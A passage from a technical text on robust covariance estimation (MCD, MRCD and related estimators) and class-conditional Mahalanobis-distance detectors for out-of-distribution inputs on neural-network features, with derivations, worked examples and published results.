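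With more features, the determinant measures the volume of the ellipsoid formed by the points at a fixed Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The ellipsoid's half-axes are proportional to the square roots of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues. The determinant is the product of these eigenvalues, so the volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. For two standardized features with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the determinant is 0.19 and the ellipse has 44% of the area it would have without the correlation. The MCD therefore picks the h observations whose ellipsoid has the smallest volume, and these can form a narrow, tilted cloud.

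The choice of subset does not depend on the units of measurement. Replacing x by Ax + b multiplies the determinant of every subset's covariance by |A|², so the same subset still has the smallest determinant and the robust distances stay the same.

The scikit-learn example *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance* uses 125 points, 25 of which are outliers with a large spread in the second feature. The true variance of that feature is 1. The classical estimate is 7.5, and the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimate is 1.2.

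### How many observations to keep

The number h determines how many outliers the estimate can withstand. The breakdown value is the smallest fraction of bad observations that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the classical mean and covariance it is 1/n, because one observation can drag them anywhere. For the MCD, with features in general position, it is

min(n − h + 1, h − p)/n

The term n − h + 1 is the smallest number of outliers that forces at least one into every subset of size h, which lets the estimated variance grow without limit. With h − p outliers, the estimated variance can fall to zero in some direction, making the covariance singular. This can happen because any p points lie on a common hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. If h − p outliers lie on the hyperplane through p good observations, together they form a subset of size h whose covariance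 has zero determinant, and the MCD would choose that subset.

The breakdown value is highest when h is (n + p + 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 100 and p = 10, this gives h = 55 and a breakdown value of 45%. With h = 75, the breakdown value is 26%.

Keeping fewer observations makes the estimate noisier when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this by relative efficiency: at 20%, the MCD needs five times as many observations as the ordinary covariance to estimate a variance equally well. Hubert and colleagues give these large-sample figures for Gaussian data:

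| Subset | Efficiency, 2 features | Efficiency, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Half the data | 6% | 20.5% |
| Three quarters of the data | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| Half the data, then reweighting | 45.5% | 82% |

Reweighting, which the last row includes, brings back good observations that the first subset left out.

### The concentration step and FAST-MCD

Trying every subset is infeasible because 100 observations have about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets of size 75. Practical algorithms rely on the concentration step, or C-step, which improves any given subset. It computes the subset's mean and covariance, uses them to score all n observations, and takes the h observations with the lowest scores as the next subset.

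A C-step never raises the determinant. Let m₁ and S₁ be the mean and covariance of the current subset, with divisor h, and let m₂ and S₂ be those of the next one. Over the current subset, d² computed from m₁ and S₁ averages exactly p. The next subset contains the h lowest scores, so its average is at most p. Measuring from m₂ instead of m₁ can only lower this average, because a set's own mean minimizes its sum of squared distances. The average then equals tr(S₁⁻¹S₂), so

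tr(S₁⁻¹S₂) ≤ p

The p eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ therefore average at most 1. Their product is |S₂|/|S₁|. Nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so |S₂| ≤ |S₁|.

Suppose we start with a bad subset of the ten values, 3 to 8 and both 50s. Its mean is 16.6. The value 1 is 15.6 away from the mean and the 50s are 33.4 away, so the next subset is 1 to 8. The variance drops from 427 to 6 in one step.

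Repeated C-steps must stop eventually, because there are only finitely many subsets, but they can stop at a subset that is not the best one. FAST-MCD, the algorithm that Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published in 1999, therefore tries many starting points:

1. Draw p + 1 observations at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Take the h observations closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and apply two C-steps.
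3. After many such starts, keep the ten subsets with the lowest determinants.
4. Apply C-steps to these until they stop changing, and choose the lowest determinant.

The random draws are small because a small draw is more likely to be clean, meaning free of outliers. If 30 of 100 observations are outliers and there are ten features, a draw of 11 is clean about 1.5% of the time, so 500 draws almost certainly include a clean one. A draw of 55 would be clean about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. With many features, even the small draws are rarely clean. With 50 features and 30% outliers in a large sample, only about one draw of 51 in 80 million is clean.

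DetMCD, a later algorithm that Hubert and colleagues describe, replaces the random draws with six deterministic starting estimates, such as the features' rank correlations. It is faster and gives the same answer every time on the same data, but its results can change slightly when the features are replaced with linear combinations of them.

### Correcting the scale and reweighting

The chosen subset consists of the most central observations, so its covariance is too small even when there are no outliers. For Gaussian data the consistency factor corrects this in large samples. If α is the share of observations in the subset and q is the value that a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom stays below with probability α, the factor is

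α / P(χ²ₚ₊₂ ≤ q)

With ten features and half the data kept, the correction factor is 1.53. With one feature and 80% of the data kept, it is 2.28, which lowers the score of the value 50 in the example from 18.6 to 12.3 standard deviations. This correction is too large because the factor is calculated as if the two discarded values were the natural tails of a Gaussian.

Reweighting then scores all n observations with the corrected estimates, keeps those with d² below the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff, and recomputes the mean and covariance from them, with a new consistency factor. In the example, it keeps observations 1 to 8. The reweighted estimates have the same breakdown value as the initial ones and much better efficiency.

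The consistency factor depends on the distribution of the good data. Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026), in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, use a version for Student-t data, which resemble Gaussian data but have heavier tails. With two features and three degrees of freedom, the factor for an estimate from half the data is 8.4, compared with 3.3 for Gaussian data. Using the Gaussian factor on these Student-t data would make every squared distance about 2.6 times too large, and many good observations would look like outliers. Even the right factor leaves an error in samples of ordinary size, so they simulated samples of 50 to 500 observations with up to eight features and fitted further corrections for both the covariance and the distance cutoffs.

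### Do robust distances find outliers everywhere?

In *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points* (1990), Rousseeuw and Bert van Zomeren argued for robust distances. They used a relative of the MCD, the minimum volume ellipsoid, which is the smallest ellipsoid that contains h of the observations. In a comment titled *Outliers Everywhere*, Hawkins and Cook (1990) objected that the method may flag outliers in almost any data set, including clean ones.

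Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, tested this for the MCD. They simulated 10,000 clean Gaussian samples of each size and counted how often each method found at least one outlier. They set every cutoff so that this should happen in 1% of samples. The results for ten features, in percent, were:

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
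|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical distance, Beta cutoff | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MCD, chi-squared cutoff | 88.6 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Reweighted MCD, chi-squared cutoff | 32.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MCD, Hardin and Rocke's F cutoff | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Forward search | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Hawkins and Cook's claim plainly holds when the chi-squared cutoff is used. The usual advice is to have more than five observations per feature, which Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues trace to Rousseeuw and van Zomeren. Following that advice is not enough here, because even with samples of 100, or ten observations per feature, the MCD flagged outliers in 89% of clean samples.

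An observation outside the MCD subset had no part in estimating μ and Σ, so the chi-squared cutoff is too low for it, as for any new observation. The estimate is also much noisier than n suggests. Hardin and Rocke's 2005 paper treats the MCD covariance as an ordinary covariance matrix with m degrees of freedom, where m is well below n, and approximates the scores outside the subset by

d² ≈ pm/(m − p + 1) × F(p, m − p + 1)

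When n = 100, p = 10 and the estimator uses half the data, the large-sample efficiency of 20.5% suggests an m of about 20. The 97.5% cutoff would then be about 64, compared with the chi-squared value of 20.5. This efficiency is too low for so few observations, so Hardin and Rocke adjust m with a formula fitted to simulations. The adjusted cutoff is still roughly twice the chi-squared value.

So the objection applies mainly to the cutoff. Riani and colleagues see a wider problem with this class of methods, since correction factors alone did not fix the error rates in small samples. Their alternative, the forward search, starts with a small central subset and adds observations one at a time, nearest first, updating the mean and covariance at every step. Each time, it compares the distance of the nearest observation still outside the subset with the distance expected in clean data. If there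 is a cluster of outliers, this distance peaks just before the first of them enters, then falls as the estimates adapt to the cluster.

They applied the search to 100 forged Swiss banknotes with six measurements each. The distance peaked when the subset contained 85 notes, and the other 15 formed a loose cluster, perhaps the work of a second forger.

The forward search also found the most outliers in the simulations. With 200 observations, five features and 30% outliers, masking left the classical distance unable to detect the outliers, and the MCD with Hardin and Rocke's cutoff did little better. These outliers were hard to find because they were shifted by only 1.5 standard deviations in every feature. That gives a squared distance of about 11, which is below even the chi-squared cutoff of 12.8 for a single observation. The MCD does far better when the outliers are distant.

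### Choosing the subset size from the data

A user who knew the share of outliers could set h just below the number of good observations. Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, estimate this point with the peak from the banknote data. For each candidate h, they find the smallest distance among the observations outside the subset. They choose the first h at which this distance is at least as large as at every other size within 0.08n of h. Unlike the forward search, this rule needs no Gaussian threshold.

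Computing an MCD for every h would be slow. Ranking the observations once by projection depth, which measures how central a point is when the data are projected onto many random lines, avoids this. The first h observations in this ranking form the subset of size h.

In simulations with ten observations per feature and distant outliers, the rule kept 87% to 90% of the data on average when 10% were outliers, and about 70% when 30% were. In heavy-tailed data with 2,000 observations, 200 features and a tight cluster of outliers making up 10% of the observations, the final covariance had a Stein loss of 91, compared with 123 for a fixed subset of three quarters of the data. Stein loss is relevant to a detector because it penalizes underestimated variances especially heavily.

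Li and Jin also prove that on clean data the selected share approaches 1 as n grows. Their theory for contaminated data covers only the case where a small share of outliers lies at a single point and the number of features is fixed. According to Li and Jin, the method in *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) instead picks the h for which the estimates and the flagged outliers change least under resampling.

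### Too few observations for the MCD

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator uses only h of the n observations, which makes a shortage of data worse. If h is at most the number of variables p, every subset of h observations has a covariance matrix with determinant zero, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing among them. Since h may be little more than half of n, n must exceed about 2p, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5p.

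The MCD can be computed from 30 observations of ten features, with h = 20. But a covariance matrix estimated from 20 clean observations chosen at random would give new normal observations an average d² of 25, compared with 16.6 when all 30 are used. The MCD uses the 20 most compact observations, so the smallest eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are even lower. The MCD cannot be computed for the image inspection data in the previous section, which have at most 391 images and 1,792 features.

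Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, combine the MCD with linear shrinkage. Their estimator, the MRCD, first standardizes each feature with its median and a robust measure of spread. For a subset H with covariance S(H), it then forms

K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)cS(H)

where T is the target, c the consistency factor and ρ the target's weight. The MRCD picks the subset for which K(H) has the smallest determinant. The target can be the identity matrix, or a matrix with the same robustly estimated correlation for every pair of features.

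The C-step still cannot increase the determinant, because ρT is the same for every subset and the argument above therefore gives tr(K₁⁻¹K₂) ≤ p. The algorithm uses the same six starting estimates as DetMCD.

Ledoit and Wolf choose the weight that minimizes the error in Σ. The MRCD instead uses the smallest ρ that keeps the condition number below a cap κ, by default 50. If the covariance is already well-conditioned, ρ is zero and the result is essentially the MCD. If the target is the identity and cS(H) has largest eigenvalue λ and smallest eigenvalue 0, the weight is

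ρ = λ/(λ + κ − 1)

In the earlier case with 100 features and 50 observations, the largest eigenvalue of S was about 7.7. With no observations discarded, this rule gives a weight of about 0.14, much lower than Ledoit and Wolf's 0.72. The lower weight is probably an advantage, since the detector in that case was better at detecting shifts along narrow directions with a weight of 0.1.

Choosing the cap is a matter of judgement, like choosing the size of a ridge. For the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), without standardization or trimming, a cap of 50 gives the query (1, −1) a score of 51. A cap of 1,000, which appears in the paper's description of its algorithm, gives 1,001.

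### How the MRCD performs

Boudt and colleagues simulated Gaussian data and placed outliers along the direction with the smallest variance, where they are hardest to detect. The table shows the mean squared error of the covariance estimates for 200 observations and 200 features, with outliers at a distance of 50 and the identity matrix as the MRCD's target.

| Estimator | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
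|---|---|---|---|
| MRCD, half the data | 0.0079 | 0.0093 | 0.011 |
| MRCD, three quarters | 0.0056 | 0.0065 | 1.10 |
| MRCD, all the data | 0.0042 | 0.41 | 2.27 |
| OGK | 0.0058 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| RMCD, half the data | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.013 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.0013 | 6.9 | 31.6 |

OGK builds a covariance matrix from robust estimates for each pair of features and then corrects its eigenvalues. RMCD, another regularized MCD, assumes that most entries of Σ⁻¹ are zero and takes longer to compute.

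Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is the most accurate estimator on clean data, but its error grows more than 5,000-fold with 20% outliers. The MRCD barely changes as long as the subset size h does not exceed the number of good observations. Once outliers enter the subset, they inflate the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which causes the rule to set a much higher regularization weight ρ. With 20% outliers, the average ρ was 0.82 when h = n, compared with 0.05 when h was three quarters of n. A surprisingly high ρ therefore suggests that h may be too large.

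The gains are smaller for Σ⁻¹, which the detector uses. With 20% outliers, reducing h from all the data to three quarters cut the error in Σ by a factor of more than 60, but cut the error in Σ⁻¹ only from 0.227 to 0.192. Removing the outliers does not supply the missing information about the low-variance directions.

The MRCD did well on a real dataset with far more features than observations, the infrared spectra of 39 gasoline samples at 226 wavelengths. Six of the samples contained added ethanol. Boudt and colleagues computed the estimate for a range of subset sizes h, and it jumped at h = 34, when the subset had to include at least one of the six. With h = 33, all six stood out clearly.

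They also used the MRCD to predict murder rates in the 50 US states from 25 demographic variables. Ordinary regression showed no outliers. The MRCD-based regression flagged Nevada, where the murder rate was higher than predicted, and California, where it was lower. Both states had very small errors in the ordinary regression because their data had shifted the fit towards their own murder rates.

The MRCD still has no good formula for its cutoff. Boudt and colleagues found that neither the chi-squared nor the F distribution fits its distances when p is large relative to n. A conformal threshold works if the calibration observations are clean, but they usually come from the same contaminated source as the reference sample. If 5% of them are outliers with high scores, a threshold meant to flag the top 2.5% will lie among the outliers' scores, and the detector will miss many similar outliers.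 With few observations, checking the highest-scoring calibration points by hand is probably worthwhile.

### Downweighting observations instead of discarding them

Robust M-estimators keep every observation but give distant ones less weight. Tyler's estimator, from 1987, divides each observation's contribution to the covariance by its own squared distance, so that only its direction matters. Couillet and McKay (2014), in *Large Dimensional Analysis and Optimization of Robust Shrinkage Covariance Matrix Estimators*, study two versions that add shrinkage. With the mean known to be zero, one of them solves

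C = (1 − ρ) × (1/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ / (xₖᵀC⁻¹xₖ/p) + ρI

C appears on both sides, so software solves the equation by iteration. Unlike Tyler's original, this estimator can handle more features (p) than observations (n) if the weight ρ exceeds 1 − n/p. With 50 observations and 100 features, ρ must be above 0.5.

For data with many features and no outliers, Couillet and McKay prove that the two versions perform equally well with their best weights, and they show how to estimate those weights. They leave open which version resists outliers better.

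These estimators suit data with occasional extreme values in scattered directions, but they are weak against clusters of outliers. In Tyler's estimator with p features, a fraction ε of observations along one direction contributes εp times the current variance in that direction. With ten features, the estimate cannot converge once a tenth of the observations point the same way. Shrinkage with weight ρ raises this limit only to 1/((1 − ρ)p), or 3.6% for 100 features and ρ = 0.72.

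### Single bad values and structured data

The MCD and MRCD discard whole observations, which loses good values when only one feature of an observation is wrong. If each value has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 63% of observations with 100 features contain at least one bad value, so any subset of half the observations will include bad values. Cellwise methods downweight or replace individual values instead.

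Most of these methods need more observations than features and can handle only about 20 features, according to the review *Cellwise Outliers* (2026). One exception is cellRCov, from *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (2025), which handles both single bad values and entirely bad observations. It estimates the leading principal directions robustly and adds a regularized covariance for the remaining directions.

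Known structure in the features can also reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose each observation contains readings from 10 sensors at 20 times, or 200 features. The ordinary MCD needs subsets of more than 200 observations. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) uses the matrix MCD, which assumes that the covariance is a product of one matrix for the sensors and one for the times. This reduces the number of separate variances and covariances from 20,100 to 265, and subsets of four observations are enough to compute the estimate. The assumption fails if the correlations between sensors change over time, and more observations will not correct the resulting error.

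## Class-conditional detectors on neural-network features

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the layer before. A detector can treat one layer's activations as the p features of an observation and score them with the Mahalanobis distance. For image classifiers, detectors usually use the penultimate layer, which is the last one before the output. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, this layer has 2,048 features.

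Raw pixels would make poor features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so its covariance matrix would have about 11 billion distinct entries. Pixel values also change a lot for reasons that don't affect the class. Moving a dog slightly to the left, for example, alters thousands of them. A trained classifier has learned to ignore much of this variation, and its penultimate features tend to group images of the same class together.

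The features therefore form several clusters, one for each class. A single mean could fall in the empty space between them, and the detector would then give its lowest scores to inputs that resemble no class. A class-conditional detector avoids this by using a separate mean for each class.

### The algorithm of Lee and colleagues

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It needs a trained classifier and labelled training data, but no retraining:

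1. Run the N training inputs through the network and record the feature vector f of each.
2. Compute the mean μ̂_c of the features in each of the C classes.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ̂ from all N deviations. This is the tied covariance.
4. For a new input, compute d² to every class mean and take the smallest value as the score.

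Because the detector uses the smallest distance, an input counts as normal if it fits any one class. With more classes, an unfamiliar input is more likely to lie near one of them by chance. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known request types in their chatbot experiments from 3 to 20, out-of-domain requests moved 20% closer to the nearest class mean.

The original method has two refinements. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class, calculates how d² to that class depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers d²:

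x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓd²)

This lowers the scores of both normal and OOD inputs, but it also separated them better in the experiments. The second refinement computes a score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. Early layers of an image network produce a grid of activations for each channel, so Lee and colleagues average each grid into one number. They then fit class means and a tied covariance for each layer, and choose the weights by logistic regression on examples of normal and abnormal inputs.

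The table shows how much each refinement contributed. The network is a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the OOD images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, rescales the classifier's output probabilities and perturbs the input.

| Detector | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
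| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The distance alone did much worse than ODIN, but adding either refinement made it better than ODIN. With both, the detector beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. It also did well on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. On one strong attack against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector.

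For these OOD results, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using images from the same OOD dataset that they tested on. They also tried choosing them with adversarial images, which requires no OOD data. The FPR then rose from 3.6% to 24.2% for the CIFAR-10 network in the table, and from 8.1% to 58.1% on the same house numbers for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. ODIN's performance fell even more, so the Mahalanobis detector stayed ahead, but the figures from adversarial tuning are a better guide to performance on unforeseen inputs.

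### Does a softmax classifier have Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking Gaussian classes to the softmax, the last step of most classifiers. For each class c, the network computes a score, or logit, w_cᵀf + b_c from the penultimate features f. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them to give the class probabilities.

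Suppose that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance to the mean of class c expands to

d_c² = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given f is proportional to q_c exp(−d_c²/2), where q_c is the share of inputs in that class. The first term of the expansion is quadratic in f, but it is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes. The remaining terms are linear in f or constant, and the result is exactly a softmax with

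w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = ln q_c − μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c/2

If the classes had different covariance matrices, the quadratic terms would differ and would not cancel.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse, which the detector relies on, is false. Take a single feature f that is never negative, with density e^(−f) in class A and 2e^(−2f) in class B. The log of the ratio of these densities is f − ln 2, which is linear, so a softmax gives exactly the right probabilities. Yet neither class is Gaussian, and the variance of class A is four times that of class B. More generally, the classifier remains a softmax if the densities of all classes are multiplied by the same function of f and rescaled. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" follow a Gaussian.

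A softmax also doesn't constrain the distribution of the features along most directions in the feature space. The class probabilities depend on the features only through the differences between the weight vectors w_c, and with ten classes these differences span at most nine directions. In a network with 512 penultimate features, such as the one Lee and colleagues used, the features could have any distribution along the other 503 directions without affecting the output.

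To support the Gaussian assumption experimentally, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and found about the same accuracy as with the softmax. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accepts this as support. The support is weak because the quadratic term cancels in this comparison too. In the example with classes A and B, if the classes are equally common, assigning observations to the nearer mean is right 62.46% of the time and the best possible rule is right 62.5% of the time, even though the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong.

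The detector depends heavily on the quadratic term, unlike the classifier. Suppose two Gaussian classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and their features are uncorrelated with variance 1. The softmax gives the point (2, 10) a 99.97% probability of belonging to the second class, because the second feature has no effect on the logits. But the point's d² from the nearest class mean is 100, whereas the average for members of that class is 2.

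The method does not need a softmax classifier. In the successful tests described earlier, Bolluyt and Comaniciu used class means and a tied covariance with general-purpose image models that they had not trained on the classes being tested. On one of their datasets, which consists of cell images from breast tumours, the models matched only 22% to 32% of images to the correct class name. The Gaussian model therefore has to be justified by how the features are distributed and how well the detector performs.

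### One covariance matrix or one per class

The best reason to use the tied covariance is that it needs far fewer observations per class. It is an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, so every training input contributes to the same matrix. The table compares it with separate matrices for three typical cases. The formula for the loss of separation, 1 − √(1 − p/n), comes from the earlier analysis of anomalies with a shifted mean.

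| Training set | Features | Images per class | p/n, one class | Separation lost | p/n, all classes pooled | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 500 | 1.02 | no inverse | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,024 | about 1,280 | 0.80 | 55% | 0.0008 | 0.04% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, or about 1,280 per class. SwinV2-B, a modern image network, has 1,024 penultimate features. With p = 1,024 features and n = 1,280 images, a covariance estimated from one class would make new members of that class score about five times too high on average, by the factor 1/(1 − p/n). A covariance pooled across all classes is almost exact because it uses all 1.28 million images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same total number of images, but separate covariances are feasible only for CIFAR-10, which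 has ten times as many images per class.

Separate covariance matrices also make distances harder to compare across classes. With a tied covariance, the class with the smallest d² also has the highest density at the test point. With separate covariances, the density also depends on the determinant |Σ_c|, so the detector should compare d_c² + ln|Σ_c|. Otherwise it favours classes with a large spread, because a larger spread makes distances smaller. The determinant is hard to estimate from few observations.

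A tied covariance biases the scores when the classes have different covariances, and more data will not reduce this bias. The average d² of members of class c is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ_c. If the variance of a class is 20% above the pooled variance in every direction, its members average 1.2p. With 1,024 features, that is 1,229 instead of 1,024. The standard deviation of d² for Gaussian data with the pooled covariance is only about 45, so a threshold suited to a typical class would flag most members of this one.

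Neither a tied covariance nor a separate one for each class is safe in general, but the tied covariance has proved more practical. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that Gaussian mixtures, which can give each class its own covariance, have worked on small datasets when the network's training was changed. Attempts to fit them to already trained networks at the scale of ImageNet have failed. One compromise is to shrink each class covariance towards the tied one, as Jerome Friedman proposed for classifiers in 1989. This seems worth trying with 5,000 images per class. With 1,280 images per class and 1,024 features, the best weight on the tied matrix would probably be high.

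### Adding a class from a few examples

With a tied covariance, a class can also be added without retraining the network. The new class uses the existing covariance, so only its mean has to be estimated. A mean can be computed from a single example, while a separate covariance for 768 features would need at least 769 examples to be invertible.

Lee and colleagues also update the covariance, weighting the old matrix by C/(C + 1) and the new class's covariance by 1/(C + 1). In one test, they started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the rest one by one. They measured the trade-off between old-class and new-class accuracy as the area under a curve. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, against 32.9% for straight-line distance to the class means and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained as classes arrived.

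The covariance update can do harm when examples are very scarce. A single example has zero covariance around its own mean, so the update shrinks the tied matrix and multiplies every distance by 1 + 1/C. With ten classes (C = 10), all scores rise by 10%, including those for the old classes.

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, leave the covariance fixed. Their system, PLDA, flags an unfamiliar input, asks a person for its label and updates only the mean of the class:

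μ_c ← (mμ_c + f)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of examples seen so far. The feature-extracting network is frozen too, so learning one class cannot damage what the system knows about another. Kaymak and colleagues report accuracy close to that of a model trained on all the classes together. The approach assumes that new classes vary in roughly the same way as the old ones, which is more plausible when the original classes were numerous and varied.

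Even a mean needs a fair number of examples when there are many features. If Σ is known and a class's mean is estimated from m examples, other members of the class have an average d² of p(1 + 1/m), where p is the number of features. With 768 Gaussian features and five examples, the average is 922 instead of 768. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate for established classes would then flag about 97% of the new class's members. With 100 examples, the average would be only 8 points too high. Dividing d² for each class by 1 + 1/m would correct the average.

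PLDA instead counts a class as learned only after a set number of updates to its mean, and until then it treats inputs near that mean as OOD. The system requests more labels as a result, but the provisional mean still helps it recognize further examples of the new class.

### Which layers to use

Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected OOD images better than the penultimate layer did. Müller and Hein nevertheless describe a general move to using only the penultimate layer, which removes the need for layer weights and for abnormal examples to set them. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied this single-layer version to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, adding 10⁻⁵ to the diagonal of the tied covariance. On three kinds of disturbance, including shuffled recording channels, it outperformed detectors based on the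 network's predictions.

Old and new results are hard to compare because "Mahalanobis" in recent papers usually means the penultimate-layer version with no input perturbation, which was the weakest version in 2018. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an average FPR of 66.5% for this version with a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets.

Using several layers can still help. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) gradually replace a network's prediction with a cautious default as the distance grows. They found that in deeper networks, averaging d² over several layers gave a better signal than the last layer alone. They fit one Gaussian per layer instead of one per class, so the method also works for networks that predict a number rather than a class.

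Their average gives every layer equal weight, so it needs no OOD examples. But since d² averages p on normal data, layers with more features have more influence on the total. Dividing each layer's score by its number of features would remove this imbalance. For ImageNet, Ziomek and colleagues estimated the means and covariances from 1% of the training data, or about 12,800 images. That is plenty for a single Gaussian with 768 features, but a class-conditional detector would have only about 13 images per class.

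### MahaVar and the spread of distances across classes

The smallest distance ignores how far the input is from all the other classes. Kim and Yoon noticed that a normal input is typically close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an OOD input tends to be at more similar distances from all of them. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore subtracts a multiple of the variance of the distances across classes:

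score = min_c d_c² − α Var_c(d_c²)

Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs, each at a squared distance of 30 from its nearest class mean. The first input is at a squared distance of 100 from each of the other nine means, and the second is at 40. The variance of the ten squared distances is 441 for the first input and 9 for the second. Subtracting α = 0.05 times the variance from the smallest squared distance gives scores of about 8 and 29.6, so the second input now looks much more suspicious.

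Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse. Late in a classifier's training, the features of each class tend to contract towards the class mean, and the class means tend to become equally distant from one another. In the ideal case, a normal input is at distance zero from its own class mean and at the same squared distance K² from every other, so its squared distances to the C class means have a variance of (C − 1)K⁴/C². An input equally far from all the means has a variance of zero.

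Expanding d_c² gives another explanation. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the variance across classes. The variance of d_c² is therefore four times the variance of the logits of a softmax classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and equally common classes. MahaVar combines the distance with a measure of how strongly such a classifier favors some classes over others.

The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR on ImageNet, averaged over five OOD datasets. MahaVar first divides each feature vector by its length, as Müller and Hein proposed, so the middle column shows the effect of that step alone.

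| Network | Features | Mahalanobis | With normalized features | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 83.9% | 45.1% | 41.3% |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 56.3% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B | 768 | 48.4% | 48.9% | 48.5% |

Most of the improvement on ResNet-50 comes from normalization. The variance term improves results by a further four points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, and by almost nothing on ViT-B. MahaVar had the best average AUROC over the three networks, 88.6%, of the 17 detectors in the main comparison. SCALE, which rescales activations, did better than MahaVar on ResNet-50, with an FPR of 38.3%, but its FPR on Swin-B was 87.6%.

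Kim and Yoon attribute the poor result on ViT-B to its 768 features, because 1,000 class means need at least 999 dimensions to be equally far apart. As a rule of thumb, they expect the variance term to help when there are at least about as many features as classes. This rule fits the three networks, but the theory behind it is less convincing. In the ideal geometry, the variance is proportional to the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. On Swin-B, that space would cover 999 of 1,024 dimensions, so even a vector in a random direction would have about 98% of its squared length there. The variance should then hardly distinguish OOD inputs, yet Swin-B gained as much as ResNet-50.

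The covariance matrix also affects these results less than the method's name suggests. Kim and Yoon add a ridge of 0.001 to its diagonal. A normalized feature vector has length 1, so the variances of its 2,048 features sum to at most 1 and average at most 0.0005. The ridge is therefore at least twice the average variance, equivalent to shrinkage with a weight of at least two thirds on the identity matrix. This may be why straight-line distance did nearly as well on normalized features, with an average AUROC of 87.4% against 87.8%. The large ridge also means that the table's middle column reflects much heavier regularization as well as normalization.

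The variance is useful only as a supplement, since on its own it had an AUROC of 59.9%, not far above guessing. Its weight α also has to be tuned on OOD images, and the best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across the three networks. On ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio version without α. On ResNet-50 its FPR was 40.0%, slightly lower than that of the tuned version. If that result holds on other networks, the ratio would be the better choice for detecting unforeseen inputs.

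## Relative Mahalanobis distance and the directions that carry the signal

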